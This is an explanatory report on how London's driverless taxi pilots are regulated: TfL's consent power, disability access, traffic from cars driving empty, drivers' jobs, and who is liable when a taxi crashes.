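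6. If TfL does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

The last rule stops TfL from blocking a company by ignoring it. It also means a service could go ahead without TfL endorsing it.

### A request made on 11 January 2027

If DVSA asks TfL for consent on Monday 11 January 2027, that day counts as the first of the six weeks, so the period ends on Sunday 21 February. Section 85 does not extend the deadline when it falls on a weekend, so a careful official would reply by Friday 19 February.

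| What TfL does | Result |
|---|---|
| Consents on 5 February | DVSA completes its assessment and decides whether to grant the permit |
| Refuses on 19 February, with written reasons | The application ends |
| Refuses on 19 February but sends its reasons on 24 February | TfL counts as having consented, because the reasons came too late |
| Asks for more information on 19 February and does nothing else | TfL counts as having consented |
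| Does not reply | TfL counts as having consented |

It would be risky for TfL to agree on the condition that the company halve its fleet. The UK government describes the answer as a "binary" yes or no, so a conditional reply might count as neither, and TfL would then lose its chance to refuse once the six weeks ran out. If TfL wanted a smaller fleet, it would be safer to refuse and give the fleet's size as its reason.

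### Why delay is still possible

The six-week limit applies only after DVSA's formal request. Before that, the government encourages companies to discuss their plans with TfL, and these talks have no time limit. If the company in the example had first approached TfL on 1 June 2026, they could have talked for 32 weeks before the six-week period began.

Companies have good reason to wait for these talks to finish. TfL decides on the application as it stands when the request arrives, so any changes have to be made before then. The UK government advises authorities to tell the applicant during the talks if their consent depends on changes, but TfL doesn't have to take part.

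In principle, a company could cut the talks short by applying to DVSA. Once DVSA was content with the application, TfL would have six weeks to decide, even if it wasn't ready. But an authority that has had too little information can reasonably refuse, and the company would then have to submit a new application. Most companies will probably wait to apply until they expect TfL to agree.

The distinction between talks and a formal request has already caused confusion. In July 2026, the technology trade body techUK (2026) said that London would have self-driving passenger services that year if TfL approved "the pilot applications now under consideration". But *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reports that none of the three groups planning services had formally applied to DVSA by mid-October. If so, TfL had not yet received a request it had to answer.

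Accounts differ on how far TfL caused the delay. Anonymous sources blamed TfL in the Financial Times, but Kersley (2026), who interviewed TfL insiders and the companies, found the causes "a lot more complex" (*Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*).

### What TfL may take into account

The Act does not list grounds for refusing consent. In the 2025 consultation, councils and developers asked for examples of reasonable and unreasonable grounds. The Department for Transport replied that the Act does not allow the government to set them, so each authority must decide for itself what matters.

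The government does suggest some topics:

- local transport plans, environmental strategies and taxi policies
- the area, the routes, and where cars would pick up and drop off passengers
- the number of cars, their model and their fuel
- what the cars would do between journeys, including driving around empty, parking and charging
- opening hours, fares and accessibility
- gaps in local transport, and the effect on existing taxis and private hire vehicles.

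TfL does not need to repeat VCA's safety assessment, or to check insurance, maintenance or staff criminal records, which are DVSA's job.

It is less clear whether TfL could refuse on safety grounds. The Act does not forbid it, and some developers feared that local authorities would repeat the national safety tests. TfL would struggle to defend a refusal based only on disagreement with VCA about the software, since VCA would have tested the car and TfL would not. TfL would have a stronger case if it objected to a particular place, such as a pick-up point outside a primary school at home time, because it would not have to dispute how well the car drives.

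According to Wright, the London Assembly Transport Committee wants strict safety standards for driverless services, data sharing and compulsory monitoring of the miles that cars drive empty. TfL can easily justify asking about data and empty miles, because they affect how it manages the roads. Setting its own test of driving ability would be harder to justify, because TfL would be duplicating VCA's work with less expertise.

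### Challenging a refusal

If TfL refuses consent, the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. The company could use any review procedure TfL offers, but otherwise its main option would be judicial review, in which a High Court judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

The Department for Transport says a decision on consent must be "legal, fair, and reasonable", which is the normal standard for public bodies. A company might win a court challenge if TfL had misunderstood the Act, relied on evidence the company never had a chance to answer, or made a decision no reasonable authority could have made.

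TfL would also be acting unlawfully if it refused every application automatically, because a public body with a discretion has to consider each case. Even a very strict policy would need to leave room for exceptions. The IWGB, a union that represents private hire drivers, is asking the Mayor and TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, to stop driverless cars altogether, and says they "have the power to say no" (IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*), but they can only refuse services case by case.

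If a company challenged TfL's refusal in court and won, the court would normally cancel the refusal and send the decision back to TfL, which could refuse again for better reasons. The judge would not decide whether driverless taxis are good for London and could not grant the permit. The company would also have to start its claim promptly, within three months at most, and get the court's permission to proceed. Going to court is a slow remedy for a company that wants a pilot permit lasting only 12 to 18 months.

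The Act doesn't settle what happens if a court cancels a refusal after the six-week deadline. The company could argue that TfL had failed to give a valid answer in time and so should count as having consented. TfL could reply that it did answer, and that Parliament meant the rule for authorities that don't. If the company won, TfL could lose its veto over that application because of a single legal mistake.

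Judicial review would be little use against slow talks. TfL has no decision to make under section 85 until DVSA sends its request, so there would be no overdue decision for a court to order. Opponents of driverless taxis can also go to court: a drivers' union, for example, could challenge a consent if TfL had ignored its own published policy.

### Adding cars and dealing with problems

If a company wants to add more vehicles to its service, DVSA has to ask TfL for consent again. The procedure is similar to the first, and TfL can consider the same issues. TfL could therefore agree to 20 cars, see how they affect traffic, and then refuse a request for 100.

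TfL's control over fleet size depends on how the permit is worded. Section 82 lets a permit specify particular vehicles or "descriptions of vehicle". If DVSA specified only a model of electric car, the company might be able to buy more of them without changing its permit. TfL would be wise to ask for the application to include a maximum number of vehicles before giving consent.

TfL has much less power to reduce a service. After a crash or a series of traffic offences, DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit without TfL's consent. DVSA normally notifies TfL and considers TfL's comments first, but TfL cannot order any of these steps. In the 2025 consultation, one council argued that local authorities and the police need to be able to stop a service immediately, and asked whether withdrawing consent would end a permit. The Department for Transport kept the scheme as proposed.

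Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the Transport Committee that TfL could not put conditions on permits because it does not issue the permits. According to Wright, she added that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". This slightly understates TfL's role, because TfL can still comment to DVSA and refuse consent for a larger fleet.

TfL can also influence permit conditions indirectly. During the early talks, it could ask a company to park its cars between journeys instead of letting them circulate. The company could promise this in its application, but DVSA would decide whether to make it a permit condition and whether to act if the company broke its promise.

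### What TfL has said it wants

TfL's policy on driverless vehicles is older than the permit scheme. In July 2019, TfL said it would not allow driverless passenger vehicles to keep circulating empty on London's roads, according to Local Transport Today's *TfL rules out empty pods on London roads* (2019). Any taxi has to drive empty to its next customer, so this is best read as a ban on driving around while waiting for a booking.

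In a newer policy statement, TfL (2025) does not repeat that rule. It says instead that self-driving services must help to deliver the Mayor's Transport Strategy, the city's long-term transport plan, and support five outcomes:

- a safer road network, with no deaths or serious injuries
- a more efficient and reliable network that gives priority to walking, cycling and other sustainable travel
- better access and shorter journeys for people with accessibility needs
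- cleaner air and lower carbon emissions
- protection from crime and terrorism, and for vulnerable people and privacy.

Helping to deliver the strategy is a higher standard than doing no harm. A safe, electric robotaxi service might still fall short of that standard if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. But the statement sets no thresholds, such as a maximum share of empty miles, so a company cannot tell from it whether TfL would consent.

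TfL's warnings about licensing are not much help either, because an APS permit exempts a company from the rules they are based on. TfL would have to answer DVSA's request on other grounds. In April 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported TfL's view that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* quoted Lord saying the same about the private hire rules.

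TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide. The committee's report, *DfT v TfL*, which the London Assembly published on 12 October 2026, notes that TfL had given no timeframe. Three days later, when the permit scheme had been open for five months, Wright reported that TfL was still drafting the guidance.

Companies would benefit from clear criteria, because it is hard to earn TfL's consent without knowing what it requires. Waymo said in September that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". The business group BusinessLDN (2026) calls the role of the Mayor and TfL "decisive" and has asked for a "clear, proportionate and predictable route to market".

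Published guidance would also protect TfL in court, because a company could not easily complain about criteria it had known from the start. But TfL would then need a good reason to depart from its guidance, which may be one reason to draft it slowly.

### The case for giving TfL more power

The London Assembly Transport Committee recommends that the government transfer the power to issue and withdraw APS permits to TfL, and let TfL set limits on fleets, when the full regulations under the 2024 Act take effect (EconoTimes). The committee accepts the current system as an interim arrangement for small trials, but says it has not heard enough evidence that London should welcome driverless services at all.

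Its chair, Caroline Russell, had already said in August that the committee "would not be expecting TfL to give consent at this stage" for fully autonomous operation (London Assembly). She said this after TfL approved the service that Uber and Wayve run with drivers aboard.

On 1 November 2026, EconoTimes relayed a Guardian report that the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles. He raised the possibility of capping their number because of their potential effects on congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, but did not propose a figure.

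The best argument for local control is that TfL runs London's buses, main roads and traffic signals, so it could see that robotaxis were delaying a bus route long before DVSA could. TfL also answers to a Mayor whom Londoners can vote out, so it would have more reason than a national agency to respond to public opposition. A YouGov survey for the committee in June found that 42% of 1,053 Londoners opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% supported them.

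There are also arguments against letting TfL decide on permits. It has no experience of regulating driverless fleets and would have to build up skills that DVSA is already developing. It also runs the buses and Underground trains that robotaxis would compete with, so companies might suspect it of protecting its fare income even if it had refused a permit for good reasons.

A fleet limit would go further than restoring the powers TfL has over minicabs. The committee has separately asked the government to let TfL cap private hire vehicles (London Assembly), which implies that TfL does not already have that power. Congestion alone would be a weak reason to cap robotaxis but not minicabs, because a car takes up the same space with or without a driver. A better reason is that a driverless fleet could grow much faster, since the company does not have to recruit a driver for each car.

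TfL could already limit the total number of cars to some extent. If it decided on a limit of 300 driverless taxis during the pilots, it could refuse consent to any application that would take the total above that, and give the limit as its reason. But the first companies to apply would use up the allowance, and TfL would still have to consider whether a later applicant deserved an exception.

### The case for one national regulator

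The government gives consistency and expertise as its main reasons for national permits. In his June 2026 letter to the committee, Connick says the current framework applies the same safety standards across Great Britain while leaving local authorities with "appropriate influence" over services in their areas.

In the 2025 consultation, one developer said it was "not feasible to design vehicles or software stacks for each city or metropolitan area". A technology industry association welcomed a national scheme because it would avoid a patchwork of laws and replace the fragmented system for taxis and private hire vehicles.

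The industry has a more convincing case on safety standards for the car itself than Russell, who wants TfL to oversee those standards as well as operations and data sharing. If London and Manchester required different braking behaviour, companies would have to build and test two versions of their software, and neither city would clearly be safer.

The arguments for national control are much weaker for permits and fleet limits. A company does not need new software to run 200 cars instead of 500, or to stop picking up passengers on a busy street. The Vehicle Certification Agency could still approve vehicles for the whole country if TfL issued the permits in London.

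The present scheme is also less uniform than its supporters suggest, because a company expanding into ten licensing areas would need ten consents, and each authority could refuse for its own reasons. An authority cannot attach conditions to its consent. If TfL has doubts about part of a service and cannot persuade the company to change it, TfL must accept or reject the whole service. This probably makes refusals and long negotiations more likely than if TfL could set conditions.

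National APS permits should avoid a problem that TfL has with private hire, where drivers licensed elsewhere can take bookings in London, making the trade harder to control. Lord told the committee that this could "potentially" affect autonomous vehicles too, according to TaxiPoint, but each APS permit names an area and every licensing authority in that area has to consent.

The most sensible division of responsibilities would leave vehicle safety with VCA and give TfL a say over local matters such as fleet size, pick-up points and empty driving. TfL should be able to set conditions as well as refuse. It would also need money for this work. Lord has said that TfL must be able to recover its enforcement costs, and companies currently pay nothing for their permits.

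### How the government could change the system

The committee wants TfL to have its new powers when the full regulations take effect, in the second half of 2027. Parliament would probably have to amend the 2024 Act first, because the Act names the Secretary of State as the authority that grants permits in England. Section 89 lets ministers use regulations to transfer that work to a traffic commissioner, one of the officials who license bus and lorry operators, but Part 5 has no similar provision for TfL.

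The Department for Transport said in April 2026 that it did not intend to amend the consent requirement. In June, Connick told the committee that the government had no plans to change TfL's role but would review the framework as services grew. Ministers may since have become more open to a change. In October, Wright wrote that Andy Burnham's government seemed uneasy about the pace of the rollout, which Keir Starmer's had strongly supported, and that more local control should appeal to Burnham because he supports devolution.

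Parliament has already let TfL license a new form of transport under national rules. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which became law in April 2026, names TfL as the licensing authority for shared electric bikes in Greater London. But TfL could not yet use the power in October, because the government had not started consulting on the detailed rules (Browning (2026), in *TfL ‘in listening mode’ as London awaits e-bike licensing rules*). Giving TfL a similar power over driverless taxis could easily take longer than the time left before the second half of 2027.

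The government could make smaller changes without a new Act. One council suggested in 2025 that authorities should be able to see and comment on DVSA's draft permit conditions, and to ask for a review of its decisions. DVSA could show TfL its draft conditions from the first London application onwards.

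## What could driverless taxis change for disabled passengers, traffic and drivers' jobs?

Londoners' main worries about driverless taxis are safety and technical failure, according to the YouGov poll that Wright describes. TfL leaves most of the safety assessment to VCA, so its decision on consent is more likely to depend on how a service would affect disabled passengers, traffic and drivers' jobs.

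Poor access for disabled people could justify refusing even a small pilot. Congestion is a weak reason to refuse a pilot of 20 cars but could be a good reason to refuse one of 2,000. A refusal based only on job losses would be the hardest to defend.

### The duties that fall away

Under the Equality Act 2010, drivers of taxis and private hire vehicles (minicabs) must accept disabled passengers and carry their wheelchairs and mobility aids where they reasonably can. They must also give reasonable help with getting in and out, help passengers find a car they have booked, and carry assistance dogs, all at no extra charge. A driver who refuses without a good reason or a medical exemption commits an offence. Firms that take minicab bookings must not turn people away because they are disabled or have an assistance dog.

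A driverless car has nobody aboard to perform the driver's duties. Under section 83 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car running under an APS permit also does not count as a taxi or private hire vehicle "for any purpose". The duties on booking firms and the rule that every London black cab must be wheelchair accessible therefore don't apply to these services, although minicabs were never subject to the accessibility rule.

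Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat peer, challenged this part of the Bill in January 2024. According to the House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* (2024), she wanted to know how services would cater for all disabled people once the older legislation no longer applied. The clause stayed in the Bill and became section 83.

Section 83 does not mention the Equality Act's separate rules on discrimination by service providers, so a passenger might still have a claim against the company. But a court case months later would not give the passenger the help at the kerb that a driver has to provide.

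### What replaces them

When deciding whether to grant a permit, DVSA must consider how far the service would improve understanding of how to design and provide such services for older or disabled passengers (section 87).

This duty is about learning how to make the service accessible and doesn't require companies to provide access. A company with no wheelchair-accessible cars could still do well on this point by testing spoken directions that guide blind passengers to the right door. DVSA only has to consider how much it would learn about access from a company, and may grant a permit even if that is very little.

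Every permit must also require its holder to publish reports on what it does to meet older and disabled passengers' needs. In the 2025 consultation, 125 people commented on what the reports should contain. The Department for Transport says they suggested waiting times, complaints, the number of journeys involving a ramp, and how often automatic ramps worked. One council wanted companies to name the disability groups they had consulted and explain what had changed as a result.

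Waiting times may be the most useful of these. A company with two accessible cars in a fleet of 20 could truthfully advertise an accessible service, even if wheelchair users waited 40 minutes and everyone else waited five. The department's guidance sets expectations for access but no formal minimum standards, so publishing both waiting times would be one of the few ways to put pressure on the company.

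The government has also set up an Accessibility Advisory Panel to help write guidance and give operators feedback on their reports. Its ten members include academics, designers, an NHS mobility specialist and people who advise the government on disabled people's transport. Members aim to meet every six to eight weeks for about two hours, according to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The panel has no formal role in granting permits, and neither DVSA nor the Secretary of State has to follow its advice. Members cannot share its papers beyond their own organisations, so the public may never learn when officials have rejected a recommendation.

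### Who would gain independence?

The government expects driverless services to help older and disabled people travel independently, and for some people this is realistic. A blind passenger who can walk to the car and get in alone would no longer have to worry about a driver refusing to take a guide dog. Someone who finds conversation with strangers stressful might prefer a car without a driver.

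Many wheelchair users may be unable to use the first services. The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and that the current plan is to run them without a driver who could help older or disabled people get in safely.

TRL's *Impact of Automation on Disabled People* suggests this is because developers usually work on making the technology safe before they turn to the passenger's experience. In the short term they may also fit it to existing vehicles, which leaves existing barriers in place. British approval rules encourage this too, because a vehicle designed from scratch without a driver's seat is unlikely to get approval yet. But the rules don't excuse an inaccessible fleet, since a company could convert a wheelchair-accessible van to drive itself and keep its steering wheel.

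A ramp alone would not be enough for wheelchair users, because someone or something has to lower it and secure the wheelchair. Some potential operators are considering passenger assistants. People who cannot drive could do the job, but an assistant in every car would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver. A cheaper option would be to send a conventional accessible taxi to anyone who asks for one. That would be fair only if the fare and the wait were about the same as for a driverless taxi.

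Booking can be a barrier too. Respondents to the consultation wanted a telephone option for people who do not use apps.

Disabled campaigners interviewed for *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) called the technology a diversion from the greater need to make public transport accessible. The GMB union, which represents taxi and private hire drivers, argues that disabled passengers often rely on reassurance "only a human driver can provide" (GMB London, *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*). The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Equality Act duties exist because many passengers do need that help.

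TfL could give poor access for disabled passengers as a reason for refusing a driverless taxi service. Access is one of the five outcomes in TfL's policy on automated vehicles, and as a public body TfL must consider how its decisions affect disabled people. The company would probably reply that TfL licenses thousands of minicabs that cannot carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair. TfL's best answer is that a minicab driver must help a passenger who can move to a car seat and must load the folded wheelchair, whereas a driverless car would have nobody to do this. The refusal would be much harder to defend if the company offered assistants or an equally quick accessible alternative.

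### How empty cars add traffic

A taxi drives without passengers on its way to the next pickup, and may also do so while it waits for a booking. Transport planners call this empty running or "deadheading".

Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week in the United States with just over 3,000 cars, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026). That is roughly 24 rides per car per day. At the same rate, the hypothetical company with 20 cars in Camden and Islington would provide about 480 rides a day.

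If the average ride is 3 miles and the car drives 1.5 miles empty to reach each passenger, the fleet would drive 1,440 miles a day with passengers and 720 without, or 2,160 in total. Whether that adds to traffic depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

| How the passengers would otherwise have travelled | Miles taken off the road each day | Net change in traffic |
|---|---|---|
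| All by minicab, with the same empty running | 2,160 | None |
| All in their own cars | 1,440 | 720 more |
| All by bus, Tube, bike or on foot | 0 | 2,160 more |
| Half by minicab, a sixth in their own cars, a third by bus, Tube, bike or on foot | 1,320 | 840 more |

The mixed case in the last row is the most realistic, although its proportions are only a guess. Even if its driverless cars never drove empty, they would still add 120 miles a day, because some passengers would have switched from buses or walking. A rule against empty running would therefore prevent most, but not all, of the extra traffic in this example. The figures also assume that minicab drivers go home when they lose a booking. If they wait for another one, traffic rises further.

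Traffic would increase much more if the cars drove around between bookings. If each car drove 2 extra miles per ride while waiting, the fleet's total would rise to 3,120 miles, more than half of them without passengers. The net increase in the mixed case would rise from 840 miles to 1,800.

A company might have a reason to keep a driverless taxi circling rather than park it. If electricity and wear cost 20p a mile, driving round the block at 8 mph would cost £1.60 an hour, which is less than the price of many central London parking spaces. A human driver would usually rather park, because circling also takes time and patience.

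A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can also cause delays out of proportion to its mileage, because one stopped car on a narrow street can hold up a full bus. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking would block its way. This is one anecdote from a long-standing sceptic.

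### Driverless taxis and the Mayor's targets

The Mayor's Transport Strategy aims to cut London's traffic by 10 to 15% by 2041 and to get people to make 80% of trips on foot, by bike or by public transport. In the mixed case above, the company would move London slightly away from both targets, because it would add 840 miles of traffic a day and 160 of its 480 rides would replace trips that count towards the 80%.

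The company's effect would be far too small to notice across London, but fleets can grow quickly. Waymo's weekly rides in the United States have increased tenfold in two years, and unofficial estimates from 2025 put its share of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco at about a quarter. Ride counts don't show how traffic changed. If most of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, the cars may have changed the city's traffic very little. To measure the effect, officials need a record of every mile the cars drive, with and without passengers, and a survey of how those passengers would otherwise have travelled. TfL would be wise to ask for both before the first pilot starts, because it cannot add permit conditions later.

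Driverless taxis could also help with the targets. When two people share a 3-mile ride, the taxi drives 4.5 miles, including the distance it travels empty, compared with 6 miles if they each drove. A taxi ride to a suburban station may also replace a much longer drive into town. Experts told the committee in June that driverless cars could benefit outer London boroughs with limited public transport. Keith Prince, a Conservative Assembly Member, suggested trials in Havering and Redbridge, where travel between suburbs is often difficult.

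At the same hearing, Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, worried that officials were asking whether the cars were safe and neglecting "whether they are useful" (Visavadia, 2026, *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). He doubted that a fleet of "zero occupancy vehicles" would make London's transport more efficient. He wanted TfL to work out where the technology would help and then hire companies to provide it. Oslo already does something like this, with self-driving vehicles in the colours of its public transport authority, Ruter.

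TfL can refuse consent, so Glenn Lyons, a professor at UWE Bristol, overstated the problem when he told the committee that London seemed to have "a gun to its head" because DfT controls the licensing. But TfL can only respond to the services companies propose, and companies have little reason to propose a shared shuttle in Havering if single passengers in Soho pay more. On 3 December 2026, the Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

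Traffic is a legitimate reason to refuse consent, and Connick lists "network management" among the matters local authorities can still influence. Wright reports in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?* that Wayve told the Assembly its next phase would involve "dozens, not hundreds" of cars. TfL could not plausibly argue that a few dozen cars would congest the whole city, but it could object to pick-up points that would block a bus route. It would have a much stronger case for refusing on traffic grounds when a company asked to expand, especially if figures from the pilot showed a lot of driving without passengers.

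### Would the congestion charge limit empty running?

The congestion charge applies to most vehicles that drive in central London during charging hours. Since 2 January 2026 it has been £18 a day, or £13.50 for an electric car whose owner pays automatically. Black cabs are exempt, but minicabs are exempt only if they are wheelchair accessible and carrying out a booking.

Under section 83, a driverless car with a permit does not count as a taxi or private hire vehicle, so it should not qualify for either exemption or be able to use bus lanes open only to buses and taxis. One council said in the 2025 consultation that it feared empty cars would fill its bus lanes. Without the minicab exemption, a driverless company would save nothing on the charge by buying accessible vehicles.

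The charge would do little to reduce empty running. In Camden and Islington it covers only the southern parts, and an operator pays the same whether a car drives 5 miles in the zone or 100. Spread over 24 rides, £13.50 is about 56p a ride. A charge for each empty mile, which London does not have, would deter empty running much more.

### How many drivers could lose work?

In 2025, London had more than 100,000 licensed private hire drivers and fewer than 20,000 taxi drivers. The figure of over 380,000 in the committee's call for evidence is national.

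Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. In April 2026, the government responded to similar concerns by saying the pilots would be so small that they were unlikely to have a significant effect on the jobs of taxi, private hire and bus drivers. Ableman, who is unenthusiastic about the current plans, also expected no major effect on private hire jobs within a year.

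The arithmetic supports them in the short term. If half of the 20-car company's 480 daily rides would otherwise have gone to minicabs, and a minicab driver completes 12 rides a day, the company would take the work of 20 drivers, or about one per car. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000, roughly the size of Waymo's in the United States, would take the work of 3,000 drivers, or nearly 3% of London's private hire drivers.

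Most minicab drivers are not employees, so few would lose their jobs suddenly, and they would first see longer waits between bookings and lower earnings. Their status also means that they generally have no right to redundancy pay. A driver who had borrowed money to buy an electric car would still have to repay the loan.

### What would a fair transition involve?

The committee wants TfL to seek "a fair transition and funding" for the private hire trade. GMB London is asking for retraining and redeployment, and wants DfT and TfL to start planning before driverless services begin. Elly Baker, the committee's deputy chair and Labour's transport spokesperson in the Assembly, said politicians "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs" if the vehicles cannot meet all Londoners' needs.

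Some drivers could become safety drivers, passenger assistants, or depot and control room staff. Safety driving is the easiest move because they already hold the required licence, but it is also the job that companies most want to eliminate. Work in depots and control rooms will last longer but employ far fewer people per ride, which is how the companies expect to save money.

Nobody has settled who would pay to help displaced drivers. Permit fees are an unlikely source, since applications are free for now. That leaves the government, TfL or voluntary contributions from the companies. A union that responded to the 2025 consultation wanted somebody to take responsibility for these drivers, but the government promised only to learn from the pilots and keep talking to unions.

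### The forecast of 38,000 new jobs

Ministers expect the self-driving industry to create 38,000 jobs across Britain by 2035. This forecast covers the whole industry, not just taxis or London, and ministers present it as the number of jobs created, without subtracting any that drivers lose.

Wolmar attributes the estimate to a "hapless consultancy report" and complains that Alexander never explained how the jobs would come about. He also finds it counter-intuitive, given how many drivers could lose their jobs. Both claims could be true, because an industry can employ thousands of engineers while its products replace thousands of drivers, but software jobs in 2035 would do little to help minicab drivers who lose bookings years earlier.

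The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, forecasts £66 billion in economic benefit by 2040, compared with the government's £42 billion by 2035. The trade body's forecast uses a later date and assumes a rollout across the UK, so it can't be used to check the government's figure. Neither forecast does much to help TfL judge a single service in a few boroughs.

### Could TfL refuse consent to protect jobs?

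TfL may take jobs into account, since the government suggests that authorities consider how the number of driverless cars would affect the taxi and private hire market. But a refusal based mainly on jobs would be hard to defend in court. Employment is not among the outcomes in TfL's policy on automated vehicles, and TfL would struggle to show that a pilot of 20 cars threatened a trade with more than 100,000 drivers.

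Its case would be stronger if it connected jobs to access. TaxiPoint reported that Hina Bokhari, a member of the committee, warned of a "massive threat" to black cabs after hearing claims that some operators abroad offer free rides to wheelchair users. Free accessible rides would be welcome, but driverless companies could take enough of the black cabs' other customers to drive them out of business, and then withdraw the free rides. Wheelchair users would then have lost the only taxis in London that are all required to carry them. Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, replied that the technology's opportunities "as yet remain unproven" and pointed to the Mayor's AI task force, which is looking at the risks and benefits.

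## Who is responsible when a driverless taxi crashes or breaks the law?

At 7pm on Monday 8 March 2027, one of the hypothetical company's 20 taxis runs a red light in Camden and breaks a cyclist's leg. The taxi has a passenger in the back and no safety driver. The company has a vehicle special order and an APS permit, and the car is listed under the 2018 Act.

A cyclist injured when a driverless taxi runs a red light should get compensation from the taxi's insurer without having to prove that anyone was careless. Prosecuting someone for running the light would be much harder, and probably impossible, because the offence requires a driver. Until the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is in force, the authorities' main sanction is to withdraw the operator's approvals.

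### Who pays the cyclist?

If a human driver had hit the cyclist, she would normally have to show that the driver was negligent. Section 2 of the 2018 Act removes that step for listed cars. The insurer is liable if the car was insured and caused the accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The cyclist does not need to find the fault in the software or work out which company wrote it. The passenger could claim in the same way if he were hurt.

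Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a driverless taxi's insurer can be liable even if the taxi only partly caused the accident. The Act also treats causally related accidents as one, so if the taxi knocked a cyclist into the path of a speeding van, the taxi's insurer could not avoid paying the cyclist by blaming the van driver.

Her own carelessness could reduce the payment. According to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), the ordinary law on contributory negligence applies to the extent that the injured person caused the accident or the damage. Suppose her claim is worth £100,000 and she was riding after dark without lights. If a court decided she was 20% responsible, the insurer would pay £80,000.

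A missed software update would not reduce the cyclist's payment. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an insurer cannot limit its liability in its policy except as section 4 allows, and section 4 mainly concerns people insured under the policy. If the company had failed to install an update it knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist but could then recover the money from the company as far as the policy allowed. The same applies if the company had altered the software in a way the policy prohibited.

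After settling the claim, the insurer can pursue anyone else who was legally liable to the cyclist, which might include the software developer, a contractor that fitted a sensor badly, or another driver. The insurer would have to prove its case under the ordinary law of negligence or product liability, which could take years of argument between engineers. The main advantage of the 2018 Act is that the cyclist does not have to wait for the outcome.

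This right to recover is less useful if the company at fault is the insurer's own customer. The Department for Transport (DfT) requires pilot operators to have enough insurance for all liabilities from the vehicle and its operations. A company that both develops the software and runs the taxis may therefore be insured against its own mistakes and would pay for them mainly through higher premiums.

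Insurers told the 2025 consultation that they needed prompt access to vehicle data to settle claims. The Department for Transport decided not to require permit holders to share this data with insurers, and left access to be agreed in the insurance contract. An insurer whose policy doesn't require the data could find it difficult to prove a claim against a developer.

The section 2 rule applies only to listed cars that are driving themselves. If a safety driver had been supervising the taxi, the cyclist would claim against that person, and in practice the motor insurer, as she would after any other crash.

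### Can anyone be prosecuted for running the red light?

Passengers cannot be held responsible when a driverless taxi crashes or breaks the law, because they are not driving and have no duty to watch the road or give a warning. They could be held responsible only for their own actions, such as grabbing the steering wheel or tampering with the car's equipment.

It is less clear whether anyone else can be prosecuted. The Department for Transport tells the emergency services that liability "may fall to the piloting organisation" when a car has no safety driver, but that investigators will have to establish this case by case. The department does not name an offence the company would have committed.

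The difficulty is that the Road Traffic Act 1988 ties these offences to the person driving. Under section 36, only a person "driving or propelling" a vehicle commits an offence by ignoring a red light. Dangerous and careless driving, including the versions that cause serious injury, also require a driver. Courts have generally understood driving to mean using a vehicle's controls to direct its movement, and nobody did that in Camden.

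If a driverless taxi runs a red light, probably nobody can be convicted of the offence. A prosecutor could argue that the company was driving through its software, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes this argument harder. It describes a vehicle travelling autonomously as one controlled "not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle". It also defines a traffic infraction as something that would be an offence if an individual were in control, which suggests that Parliament did not think existing offences covered the company. These provisions are not yet in force and do not settle the question.

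Control room staff are probably safe from prosecution for driving offences if they only give advice. An employee who told the taxi it could pass a parked lorry would not be driving it. If the employee steered or braked remotely, a court might well decide that the employee was the driver, and the company would also be going beyond the remote assistance that DfT allows in a pilot.

Prosecutors would have a better chance with offences that concern how a company runs its business:

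- **Health and safety.** Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. A breach is a crime, and the fine is unlimited.
- **Unsuitable parts.** Since 1 January 2026, installing software has counted as fitting a vehicle part. A company might commit an offence if it installed an update that made its cars dangerous to use.
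- **Corporate manslaughter.** If the cyclist had died, prosecutors could consider this charge, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

A driverless taxi running one red light for unexplained reasons would be weak evidence of any of these offences. Messages showing that managers knew the software misread traffic lights in the rain and kept the cars on the road anyway would be much stronger evidence. No British court has yet tested how these offences apply to a driverless taxi.

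If one of the taxis that Uber and Wayve run with a licensed driver went through a red light, the driver could get a fine and penalty points, even if the software had made the mistake. There might be no conviction if a driverless taxi did the same.

### Penalty notices and police investigations

Minor breaches are easier to deal with. If a camera catches a driverless taxi in a bus lane, the council or TfL sends a penalty charge notice to the registered keeper, who has to pay this civil penalty whoever was driving. DfT expects the keeper to be the piloting company in most cases.

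Running a red light is a criminal offence. When a camera catches an ordinary car doing so, the police usually write to the registered keeper and require them to name the driver. For a driverless taxi, the company could truthfully reply that there was no driver. DfT tells officers who want to ticket a driverless car to follow their force's protocol, but this leaves it unclear whom they should name on the ticket.

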